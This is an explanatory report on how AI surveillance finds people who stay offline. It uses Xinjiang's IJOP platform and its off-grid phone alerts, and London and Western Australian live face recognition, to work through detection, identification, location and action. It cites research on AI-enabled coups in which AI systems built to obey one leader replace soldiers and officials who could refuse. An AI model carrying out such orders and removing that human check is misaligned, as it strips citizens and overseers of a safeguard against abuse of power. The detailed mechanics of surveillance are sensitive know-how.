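# How AI detects people and activity that stay offline, and who must act on what it finds

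## What going offline hides, and the steps from detection to action

Governments find and punish people largely through records. A mobile phone registers with a nearby mast, a card payment links a name to a purchase, and officials can suspend a bank account or driving licence. A person acts offline when no phone, account or network ties the act to a named person. Much of offline life is informal activity, meaning work, trade or movement that leaves no official record, such as cash payment or undeclared building. People live partly in this way for reasons that include poverty, religion, habit and tax. Living this way can also hide anyone a government wants to find, but AI systems that interpret camera pictures, radio signals and satellite images can now observe some of what the records leave out. Writers on surveillance disagree about how much people can still hide by staying offline.

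The disagreement matters most where a government no longer needs loyal staff. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, points out that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to do the same work would remove that check, particularly if their makers had built them to obey one leader. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), the law professor Matthew Tokson makes a similar argument about policing. His example is from December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked if he wasn't ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson argues that an automated system would have followed its orders.

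Suppose a ruler replaced most of the police with software. The easiest punishments would be those that software can carry out alone, such as freezing an account, cancelling a permit or cutting off a connection. People could respond by living on cash, sending messages by courier and meeting face to face. Some writers hold that cameras and other sensors would find them anyway. Others reply that the software could find people and still be unable to reach them.

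### Whether finding people is enough

The political scientist James C. Scott supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. He uses the term "legibility" for, roughly, how well an official who knows nobody in a place can tell who lives there and what they own. First Things' *Legibility* quotes him calling the premodern state "partially blind" because it had no detailed map of its land or its people. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Scott traces how states overcame this, with permanent surnames as a main example. When Florence tried to register its population in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, so second names were rarer where the state was less present. The registration failed, largely because Tuscans were slow to cooperate.

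Scott uses the film *Witness*, in which a detective looks for an Amish boy, to show what an outsider faces without such records. The detective can't use the telephone directory because the Amish do not use telephones, and many families share a surname. He makes no progress until the boy's mother cooperates. Such an outsider depends on what Scott calls a "local tracker", who can also mislead him.

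Face recognition could reduce this dependence, since a stranger with a photograph and enough cameras may no longer need the neighbours. But Scott did not treat legibility as power in itself. Dutch records helped the German occupiers to deport Jews, although somebody still had to go to the addresses. Writing about these records in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott says that legibility "merely amplified" the state's capacity to single people out, and that the same capacity could have been used to feed them.

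Among sources that expect sensors to be enough to detect people offline, Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) goes furthest. The post forecasts systems that would notice someone littering or jaywalking, link the act to an official record and issue a fine immediately, as if every rule had its own speed camera. It mentions that cash used to let people avoid having their spending tracked, but a street camera needs no payment record. One of its examples is Lao Duan, a Chinese man blacklisted for unpaid loans. An AI system recognised his face at a major junction in Beijing, and a large screen nearby displayed it with his name, citizen number and a message calling him untrustworthy.

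The economic argument is that AI can do the watching and reading that people used to do. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) recalls Yuval Noah Harari's remark that even the KGB, the Soviet secret police, lacked the staff to read all its reports. Global Voices also claims that governments using mass surveillance rarely have to punish anyone, because people who know about the cameras restrain themselves. If so, governments would have little need to reach people. In partial support, Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance.

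Minxin Pei, who reconstructed much of China's surveillance system from local government yearbooks, calls labour and organisation the system's backbone in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). Local officials and informants do most of the checking on where targeted people physically are, and the authorities may assign five people to watch one target around politically sensitive dates. Pei estimates that the most general class of informant makes up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, most of them unpaid. Two mass surveillance programmes list between 7.3 and 12.7 million people. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if economic stagnation drove another 1 per cent of the population to protest.

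Pei also says that the technology has many blind spots, including people who do not carry their phones. But his ranking of labour over technology deserves some caution, because yearbooks presumably record manpower much better than they record classified software, and Pei says that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, come at the problem through statistics. Active dissidents are rare, so a system that scans a whole population for them raises far more false alarms than true ones, and officials must then either ignore the alarms or spend scarce staff on chasing them. Anastasopoulos and Lian also doubt that fear can do the work unaided. Deterrence of this sort is partly a bluff, in their view, and it weakens once people have watched the system fail. And people change their behaviour when they learn which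 signals the authorities rely on, for instance by leaving phones at home. (Scott has an older example. France once taxed houses by counting their windows and doors, and peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible.)

Much of this disagreement comes from treating surveillance as a single step. A government that wants to act against a person usually has to complete several steps, and better sensors help with some far more than others.

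### Four steps, and where each can fail

The steps are to detect, identify, locate and act. Detection means noticing that something is there, without yet knowing who it is. Identification attaches a name or a known record to what the sensor detected. Locating means finding out where the person is now, or where they will be when somebody arrives. Acting means imposing a consequence. It often requires follow-up, which is whatever a person or machine must do in the physical world after a detection for it to have an effect.

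Dana, an invented example, carries cash and handwritten notes between market traders in a large city. The government closed her bank account after she helped organise a strike, and she leaves her phone in a drawer. Her photograph is on a watchlist, the set of people a recognition system is searching for.

At six in the morning, a camera above a junction records Dana cycling past. The first step, detection, would have failed if she had taken a street without a camera or passed too far from the lens. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which defines the terms police in England and Wales use for live face recognition, distinguishes a camera's field of view from its "zone of recognition", the generally smaller space in which the picture is good enough to recognise a face.

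If the camera does capture Dana's face, software converts it into a template, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with the templates of people on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold the operators chose, the system sends an alert, a message that it may have found someone or something it was set to find. Identification fails if Dana's score falls below the threshold or if the authorities have no photograph of her. The software can also misidentify another woman on a bicycle as Dana.

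Even a correct alert shows only where Dana was when the camera saw her, and she is still cycling. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) calls for systems to produce alerts quickly enough for officers to respond before the person has moved too far away. It adds that acting always takes longer than producing the alert, because an operator has to assess the match and pass it to an officer, who then decides whether to approach. If Dana has turned into the market by then, the police know only her name and when and where the camera saw her.

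Officers may learn exactly where she is and still not stop her. Every team may be busy, or the nearest officer may buy vegetables from one of the traders and choose to ignore her. Worry about this kind of refusal can lead a ruler to want machines in the first place.

The order of the steps can vary, and sometimes one is skipped. A patrol can stop an unknown cyclist and then ask her name. A bank can freeze an account without anyone knowing where its owner is.

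If Dana had carried her phone, it would have completed most of the steps from detection to action at once. A registered phone on a network shows that someone is present, roughly where they are and who the subscriber is, and its accounts give the authorities something to shut off. When someone goes offline, sensors have to recover each of these pieces separately. Going offline can also attract attention. Police in China's Xinjiang region treated a phone that had gone offline as a reason to investigate.

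Several techniques restore particular steps between detection and action. Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, which can help when a camera has no clear view of a face. Pattern-of-life analysis means learning the routine of a person, vehicle or place from repeated sightings, then using that routine or a break in it. If Dana passes the same junction every Tuesday, officers can wait for her there the following week instead of responding to the alert.

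In a mesh network, devices pass messages directly to one another without a phone mast or internet provider. This keeps the messages out of a provider's records, but the devices still transmit radio signals, which a receiver can in principle detect without being able to read them. Direction finding estimates a transmitter's location from the signal received at one or more points.

### How error rates turn into staff

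Two error rates determine how much work a recognition system creates for the people who respond to its alerts. The false-positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. The miss rate is the share of people on the watchlist who pass without a correct alert. British police usually quote the true recognition rate instead, which is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system correctly flags. In the College of Policing's illustration, the system correctly flags nine of the ten people on a watchlist who walk past, so the true recognition rate is 90 per cent and the miss rate is 10 per cent.

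Police forces measure the miss rate by putting their own staff on a special watchlist, sending them through the crowd and counting the alerts. They cannot measure it in an ordinary deployment, because nobody knows who went by unrecognised.

The outcome also depends on the base rate, the share of all passers-by whom the police actually want. Imagine a city where cameras see 1,000,000 people a day, each of them once, and where 100 of those people are on the watchlist. The system misses 45 per cent of the 100, so it produces 55 correct alerts. The other 999,900 people produce wrong alerts in proportion to the false-positive rate. If one team can check 20 alerts a day, then

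teams needed = (55 + 999,900 × false-positive rate) ÷ 20

| False-positive rate | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Teams needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 55 | about 10,000 | about 0.5% | about 500 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 55 | about 1,000 | about 5% | 53 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 55 | about 10 | about 85% | 4 |

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, 99 in every 100 innocent people pass without triggering an alert. But only about one alert in 180 is correct, because innocent people outnumber wanted ones by roughly 10,000 to 1. Half of all alerts would be correct if the false-positive rate were about 1 in 18,000. The middle row of the table uses the ceiling that the College of Policing suggests for most deployments.

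The table holds the miss rate at 45 per cent for illustration. In a real system, the miss rate and the rate of wrong alerts both depend on the threshold, and a stricter threshold normally reduces wrong alerts but raises the miss rate. Loosening the threshold to catch more wanted people overwhelms the teams with wrong alerts, which is why the College warns forces against concentrating too hard on the recognition rate. A longer watchlist also makes wrong alerts more likely, because each innocent person has more chances to resemble somebody on it.

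Anastasopoulos and Lian use almost the same arithmetic. They take ten real threats in a population of a million and a system that is 99 per cent accurate, find thousands of false flags, and conclude that no amount of processing power can change the result. This conclusion is too strong, because the result also depends on the false-positive rate, which in face recognition can be far below 1 per cent. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured a rate of about 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, while the system recognised 89 per cent of listed people. At that rate the city in the example would need about 12 teams, and a government short of loyal officers might well find 12 teams it could trust even if it could not find 500.

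The objection is much stronger against using AI to search millions of ordinary citizens for "risky" ones, which Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves distinguish from confirming the identity of someone already under suspicion. When the authorities have no particular suspect, they have no photograph to match. The software has to infer intentions from movements, words and social ties, and people change all of these once they suspect they are being assessed. A low false-positive rate in face matching is very weak evidence that these inferences are accurate.

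More teams would not help catch the 45 wanted people whom the system misses each day, but repeated passes by the cameras might. If every pass carried an independent 45 per cent chance of a miss, somebody who passed once a day would have less than a 2 per cent chance of going unflagged for five days (0.45⁵ ≈ 0.018). Real misses are probably not independent, because a poor reference photograph affects every pass. Still, somebody who has to pass the cameras every morning is much less likely to go unflagged than somebody who passes once.

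### Penalties at a distance and penalties in person

The calculation of teams applies only where somebody has to go. A remote penalty is a sanction that takes effect without anyone going to the person, such as a fine, a blocked account or a refused gate. It requires a name or an account number, and usually no current location, so the authorities can skip the step at which Dana on her bicycle was hardest to pin down. (A gate does need the person to be there, but the person comes to the gate.)

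Remote penalties also change who bears the burden of mistakes. If software issues fines without a human check, 10,000 wrong alerts a day need no teams to follow them up, but 10,000 people are wrongly fined. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this to hurt the government eventually, as grievances accumulate and people learn that obeying the rules doesn't guarantee safety. If the government has people check alerts before fines are issued, it again faces the queue of unread alerts that automation was supposed to remove.

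A remote penalty needs something that the person depends on and the authorities control. Better cameras do not provide this. If the system identified Dana perfectly every morning, the government could record a fine against her name, but it has already closed her account, and she has no salary to take the money from. It could bar her from trains, but she does not take them. A public screen like the one in Beijing would still affect her to the extent that she minded who saw it. Dana is an extreme case. Most people sooner or later return to some register to rent a home, get medicine or attend school, and a government could wait for that.

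Arresting her, searching her or taking the cash requires physical presence. So does the most complete surveillance scheme that anyone has described in detail. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" as a way to stop individuals from using some future technology of mass destruction, though he offers no overall judgement on whether to build it. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. He calculates that monitoring the entire world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Nobody can be offline, because the tag may come off only where other sensors cover the room. Yet when the software flags something suspicious, a human officer reviews the feed and, if a spoken warning is not enough, sends an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

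That list includes a drone, so machines might supply the presence too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, names AI-powered mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapon swarms as two separate tools of oppression, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A government may have much of one and little of the other.

Police robots fall somewhere between them. Tokson describes robots in China that scan public places for wanted faces and follow a match until the police arrive, and others that knock a suspect over or fire a net. A robot that follows Dana keeps her location current while officers travel, but the officers still have to make the arrest, and they may refuse. A robot that fires a net leaves much less chance of refusal. If such machines became cheap and reliable enough to send after every alert, the number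 of people a government could reach would no longer depend on how many officers were willing to go.

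## Xinjiang: a silent phone as a reason to investigate

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Credible estimates put the number of people held in "political education" camps there after late 2016 at up to one million. Officials chose many of them with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combined records on the whole population and sent officers to investigate anything irregular. A phone the system could no longer track counted as irregular, so switching a phone off, which hides its owner's movements from the telephone company, could lead to a visit from an official.

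Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from Human Rights Watch's 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The organisation had obtained a copy of the mobile app officials used to communicate with the IJOP, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. Without a username or password, the researchers could reconstruct many of the pages and menus in a November 2017 version of the app, but they could not observe the central system in operation.

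### From a record to a visit

The IJOP collected information from cameras, some of which could recognise faces or see in the dark, and from Wi-Fi sniffers, which picked up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints read ID cards and faces, and some also took identifiers from people's phones without their knowledge. Drivers had to swipe an ID card to buy petrol, so the system could compare the person at the pump with the car's registered owner. The system also used electricity readings and, apparently, parcel records. Officials added what they learned on home visits, including a person's blood type and the colour of their car.

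The national ID card number linked these records, so a record from one source could expose a gap in another. Someone who left a phone at home still used electricity, bought petrol and passed through checkpoints.

When the system found an irregularity, it sent an alert to a local officer, often as an "investigative mission". A mock example in the app's code gives a man's name, ID number and phone number, with instructions to find out whether he still lives in Urumqi, the regional capital, and to look into his family. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, then completed a feedback form. A typical form had a menu of possible explanations, followed by questions about whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. Some forms also had fields for bank accounts, relatives' phone numbers and the use of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.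 The app recorded the officer's location with each submission and scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system appeared to run on simple if-then rules, such as one that prompts an investigation if the person driving a car is not its registered owner. It is unclear how far the central computers went beyond such rules. Detecting a silent phone would not require anything more advanced, since a computer could in principle store the time of the phone's last signal and check whether a set period had passed.

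The technology was also unreliable, according to *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation based partly on leaked emails. Engineers at Landasoft, which supplied software for the platform, had to rush to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk could be released. A former police officer found, when he checked people's ID cards, that cameras had often misidentified them. Superiors nevertheless told officers that "computers cannot lie".

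### The off-grid alert

The app had separate alerts for a phone, an ID card and a vehicle that had gone "off-grid". For a phone, the officer received the number that the system had lost track of. The officer then had to find out why it had disappeared, choose a reason from a menu, and record whether the person questioned seemed suspicious and whether the case needed more work. The vehicle alert worked in much the same way but included the last place where the system had noted the car. For the other two alerts, the code contains these reasons:

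| What went off-grid | Reasons an officer could choose |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle | Left Xinjiang; unused; under repair; no longer usable; lent to someone; sold, with or without a transfer of registration; other |
| ID card | Working elsewhere; at school; on a tour; in hospital; moved household registration; left Xinjiang; left China; in criminal detention; in political education; whereabouts unclear; other |

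Most of these are ordinary events, but two of the reasons for a missing ID card mean that the government had locked up the card's owner. The platform could apparently lose track of people in state custody, and an officer would be sent to find out where they had gone. Human Rights Watch draws a similar inference from the option "left Xinjiang", since the IJOP would presumably have recorded the departure if it had been connected to police systems elsewhere in China. So some off-grid alerts reflected gaps between government databases and had little to do with anyone hiding.

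When a phone was off, officers could not use it to locate its owner, but they could start at the owner's address. The owner had normally registered the phone under a real name, and the authorities had an address for that name. If the owner had gone, officers could question the family. The app's list of "problematic" people included relatives of anyone whose whereabouts were unclear or who could not be contacted, and it prompted officers to ask why a relative's number no longer worked.

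Switching to a new SIM card was also risky. Aylin, a woman in her early twenties, told Human Rights Watch that an official called her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had had her phone number. Her mother was frightened and bought a new SIM card with her son's ID. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

### One week in June 2017

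Leaked Communist Party documents known as the China Cables record what happened to people after the system flagged them. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained the documents and shared them with media partners. They include bulletins issued by Zhu Hailun, a senior Party security official in Xinjiang. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. That week, the platform gave local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons", about 3,500 a day.

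| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome stated | 419 | 1.7% |

Officials therefore confined 16,389 people, 67 per cent of those flagged, at a rate of more than 2,300 a day. They sent 22 people to the camps for every one they detained on criminal grounds.

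The Irish Times' *China Cables* interprets these figures to mean that officials thought almost everyone the system flagged deserved detention, and the rest closer surveillance. This assumes that officials wanted to detain the 5,508 but had not yet managed to. The wording supports that assumption, and none of the stated outcomes clears anyone. But the total could include both people officials could not find and people they hesitated to detain.

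The bulletin lists six kinds of problem that officers met when checking names, but doesn't show how common each was. Some people had moved away or lived elsewhere, and some could not be traced. Others had phones that were not registered in their real names, or used somebody else's identity documents. In some cases the person was dead and someone else was using the papers. These are all failures to identify or locate someone. The other problem was that public officials and students were "difficult to handle". Even in a region with this much surveillance, a wrong name or an old address could delay an arrest.

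As a remedy, Zhu told the prefectures to investigate more in person, using police, village work teams and groups of ten households responsible for watching one another, and to question people in their homes. If someone had moved, officials in both the old and new locations were to search for them. Officials were also to enter people they considered unreliable into the platform so that its sensors would give a warning the next time. The bulletin does not break down the 24,412 by reason, so it gives no count of silent phones.

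Four days earlier, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) had been devoted to breaks in phone service, listing clues under the heading "Disconnect". The first group was 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same ID card since September 2015. More than three-quarters of them had their household registration in Kashgar, Hotan or Aksu. Each change of account would have left a record, whether the person was trying to avoid being followed or looking for a cheaper tariff.

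A second group of 1,552 people appears under the code "9.13", which Human Rights Watch associates with a crackdown on forbidden software and content on phones. The English translation is rough, but it suggests that the authorities themselves had cut these people off. Zhu ordered local officials to review each person in both groups and to report any detentions within three days. The bulletin is better evidence about suspicious account changes than about the off-grid alert, because neither group consisted of people whose phones had merely fallen silent.

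### People detained after switching off

Evidence that silence led to detention comes from the "Aksu List", a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees, all apparently Uyghurs, from one part of Aksu prefecture. An anonymous source passed it to Radio Free Asia in 2018, and Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses it. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. According to her entry, a "Ms. T" was flagged because of four calls from a foreign number. When researchers rang that number, her sister answered.

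The reasons officials gave for detaining people include going "off grid", for instance by "switching off their phone repeatedly" or by being missing for periods of time. Officials also detained people for having no fixed address, travelling without telling them, or using a phone number registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch does not say how many people officials detained for each reason, so the list shows that repeatedly switching off a phone could contribute to someone's detention, but not how often it did.

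The list is more informative about false suspicion. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, but did not allege that any of these people had committed or plotted violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because of a relative. That leaves roughly 40 people, or 2 per cent of the whole list, accused of downloading or sharing forbidden material themselves. For many others, the stated reason was circular. TRT World's *HRW* reports that journalists from the news agency AFP saw parts of the list and found many entries that gave the reason for detention simply as being "flagged" by the platform.

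The list contains only detainees and leaves out the alerts that officers investigated and dropped, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from it. But the detainees had already been through a human check. If officials had used that check to remove mistaken suspicions, the list should have contained far more people accused of something serious.

Another listed reason was the use of Zapya, an app that passes files between nearby phones without an internet connection. According to a third bulletin in the China Cables, described by The Irish Times, the app had 1,869,100 Uyghur users in Xinjiang over about a year. The authorities claimed that 32 of them had joined terrorist organisations. Even by those figures, that is about one user in 58,000, so an officer could infer almost nothing about a person from the app. A phone that is often off is probably no better as a clue, because many people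 have old batteries or work in fields with poor reception.

The Chinese government rejects this account. According to RFE/RL's *Rights Group Details Role Of Big Data To Target Uyghurs*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the Aksu report was not worth refuting and that Human Rights Watch was "full of bias". Beijing describes the camps as vocational centres that steer people away from extremism. In 2025 the Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group. These general denials do not address the individual entries on the list.

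### The same inference after a prison escape

French detectives also looked for silent phones, but in a much narrower search. In July 2018 armed men used a hijacked helicopter to free the gangster Rédoine Faïd from prison, and 3,000 police officers joined the manhunt. According to a magazine account quoted in *Identifying People Through Lack of Cell Phone Use* (Schneier, 2021), detectives searched phone records and picked out a handful of numbers that were active during the escape and went silent shortly afterwards.

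The French police had a crime, a time and a place before they looked for silent phones, whereas the IJOP treated the silence itself as the event to investigate. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose one phone in 100 goes silent on any given day for some harmless reason. If 500 phones were in use around a prison during an escape, detectives would expect about five harmless silences, few enough to check by hand. If each of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims had one phone, the same rate would produce 130,000 harmless silences a day.

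A dead phone could help narrow the search but could not lead anyone to its owner. According to the prosecutor's account in the BBC's *Rédoine Faïd case*, police monitored phones used by the gang and tracked down a young woman in Creil, north of Paris, where Faïd had grown up. They saw her let someone in a burqa into her car, and the person's build suggested a man. A few days later two people in burqas entered her flat. Police raided it before dawn on 3 October and found Faïd. About 50 officers took part in the operation, according to Euronews' *Notorious French gangster on the run for 3 months caught by police* (2018).

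The method also detects only phones that were on and then went silent, so it misses anyone who has never owned one. Having no connection can itself look strange, though, as it did at Osama bin Laden's house, which had no telephone line.

### The staff behind the alerts

Off-grid alerts in Xinjiang were easy to produce, but answering them took many people. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 cadres, officials drawn from government agencies, state companies and public institutions, to visit and watch households. If all of them served at once, there was one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, or about 1.5 per cent of that population. That is a larger share than Minxin Pei's highest national estimate for the most general class of informant. From October 2016 the "Becoming Family" programme also required officials to stay regularly in people's homes. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families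 could refuse.

Kang reports that the authorities also recruited nearly 100,000 police officers to knock on doors and collect names, fingerprints and face scans. They built more than 7,000 police outposts, often only a few hundred metres apart, so officers could usually reach a target before the person moved on. Alim, a former detainee who spoke to Human Rights Watch, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, and police immediately came and took him to a station. They advised him to stay out of public places, and after another alarm he spent weeks at home.

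Neighbours did some of the work. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher in Urumqi, became responsible for collecting information on the people in her building. At the district office she watched an official click a button marked "Push Alert", which filled the screen with the names of people to detain and interrogate. Attendance at her compound's weekly flag-raising ceremony fell from 400 to just over 100 as the arrests went on.

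The number of alerts wore officials down. One who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that he and his colleagues could never have finished their checks if they had taken them seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they went to the house and asked a leading question, such as whether he had been working in the fields for the last few days. If he said yes, they entered that in the app and closed the case. The official said that everyone wanted to leave the job and nobody was doing it properly. James Scott's point that a local tracker can mislead an outsider also applies to the government's own staff, because the platform relied on them to explain why a phone had gone silent.

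The same official described arrest quotas, which led officers to take in drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Although some people escaped suspicion because an official was tired, officials sent others to camps to meet their quotas.

Open refusal was dangerous. In 2018 a civil servant named Liu Yuliang had to help arrest a young police officer who had forced many people into the camps before the system flagged him too. Liu told Kang he had been too frightened to resist. A ruler who depends on people may not always need their consent, since fear was enough to get officials to make arrests. Fear did much less to make them check alerts carefully.

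### What newer AI could take over

The app that Human Rights Watch examined predates today's language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that many Chinese police bureaus had announced that they had adopted the language model DeepSeek for dispatch, data analysis and predicting risks. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles' features to help deploy officers. Ryan and colleagues considered these uses at a fairly early stage in late 2025 and warned that both police and vendors have reasons to exaggerate.

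Software could close an alert without sending anyone out if it could search the hospital, school, border and detention records that might explain a missing ID card. The main difficulty is connecting the databases, which Ryan and colleagues describe as at least as complex as collecting the data. Automation might also save officials less work than expected. In the week covered by Bulletin No. 14, they confined two-thirds of the people flagged, so perfect screening of the other third would still have left more than 16,000 people to collect.

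Newer cameras could be more useful for finding someone whose phone is off. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation, describes Hikvision equipment that lets police search footage by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat. Officers no longer have to watch the recordings themselves, but they still have to go and pick the person up. Ryan and colleagues cite a police newspaper's account of a case in Hangzhou, where a computer system matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

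Police could also use AI to supervise the officials. The IJOP app already recorded an official's location when they submitted a form. A language model could compare thousands of these forms and flag a village where missing people were always recorded as working in the fields. None of these sources reports police using a model this way, but doing so would require no new sensors and would make the tired official's shortcut much riskier.

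Visits and home stays would be harder to replace. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that China's new law is so broad that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce it. That is plausible for online posts. But the law also forbids parents to pass on ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and a conversation at home leaves no record unless a device or a guest is there to hear it. In *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, Tatlow and Feng (2026) quote official terms from a study of 346,298 Chinese procurement records, including "Become a Family Campaign" and the slogan "No Cracks, No Blind Spots, No Gaps".

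Even when the state watches people closely, stopping them from acting still takes a lot of labour. Kang reports on the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province, on the other side of the country from Xinjiang, who have spent 16 years contesting the seizure of their land. More than a dozen cameras surround their house, and the government receives their train bookings, messages and phone calls. They have tried about 20 times in recent years to take their complaint to Beijing, and each time masked men have come to seize them, often before they could set off. According to criminal charges sent to the father in April 2025, stopping the family's petitions cost the police about $37,000.

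## Live face recognition in London and Western Australia

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publish figures for every use of live face recognition, and Western Australia's police have published the totals from a five-month trial in 2026. By contrast, most of what outsiders know about Xinjiang's system comes from leaks. The London and Western Australian forces both scan everyone who walks past a camera to find a few people whose photographs they already hold. Some had kept out of official sight for years. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that an alert at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival led officers to a 58-year-old man of no fixed address whom the courts had wanted since 2015.

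### From a face to an alert

The software uses a neural network to turn each face into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people until it produces similar lists for two pictures of one person, but not for pictures of different people. They don't decide in advance what each number stands for.

A common way to compare two templates is to treat each as a direction and measure how closely the directions match. Real templates usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a man's watchlist photograph gives (0.6, 0.8), and an image of him in poor street light gives (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together and adding the results gives a score of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger whose template is (1, 0) scores 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 against the same photograph. If the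 threshold is 0.64, only the man triggers an alert.

The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.64 at every deployment listed in its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). That number is a point on the software's own scale, not a 64 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. The threshold has to be strict because the software makes so many comparisons. On 12 February 2026, cameras at Oxford Circus scanned about 41,000 faces against a watchlist of 17,282 entries, which makes roughly 700 million comparisons. The police counted all nine resulting alerts as correct and made two arrests.

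When officers review an alert, they look at the two images, the score and conditions such as lighting, according to the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. An alert alone is not grounds for arrest. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in Victoria, central London, where the system alerted an officer in a van and other officers on the street stopped a man. They questioned him briefly and let him go because the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

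London's watchlist grew from about 17,000 entries at the start of 2026 to about 18,500 by October. Most of the pictures come from police custody, and Reuters reports that images from CCTV footage are not accurate enough to use. Someone who has never been photographed in custody is therefore unlikely to be on the list, even if they have committed a crime. Western Australia's list had around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

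### What the alerts led to

*LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) cites the Met's annual report, which recorded 2,077 alerts from 203 deployments in the year to September 2025.

| | London, year to September 2025 | Western Australia, June to October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces scanned | more than 3 million | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 10 | 9 |
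| Arrests | 962 | 122 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | about 0.0003% (1 in 300,000) | 0.00065% (1 in 153,000) |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 0.5% | 3.1% |

The last two rows show why people can quote very different error rates for the same cameras. Both police forces publish false alerts as a share of faces scanned, which is in effect the false-positive rate. False alerts as a share of all alerts matter more to an officer deciding whether to trust one, and in Western Australia that share was nearly 5,000 times the published rate. The police could lower the published rate, without improving the software, by scanning more people in places where hardly anybody resembles a person on the list.

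Wrong alerts are now rare even as a share of all alerts. SW Londoner reports from deployment records that they fell from 87.5 per cent of the Met's total in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. At London's recent rate, the imaginary city used earlier, with a million passers-by a day, would have about three wrong alerts a day, so a handful of teams could check every alert, although they could not be near every camera.

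Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged in London, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Eight of the ten were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The sample is small, but if 40% of the people passing the cameras had been black, at least eight of ten people picked at random would be black only about once in 80 tries. The software may be biased, although Jacques reports that the National Physical Laboratory found it balanced by ethnicity at the thresholds the Met uses. The watchlist could also matter, since the more black people it includes, the more chances each black passer-by has to resemble someone on it.

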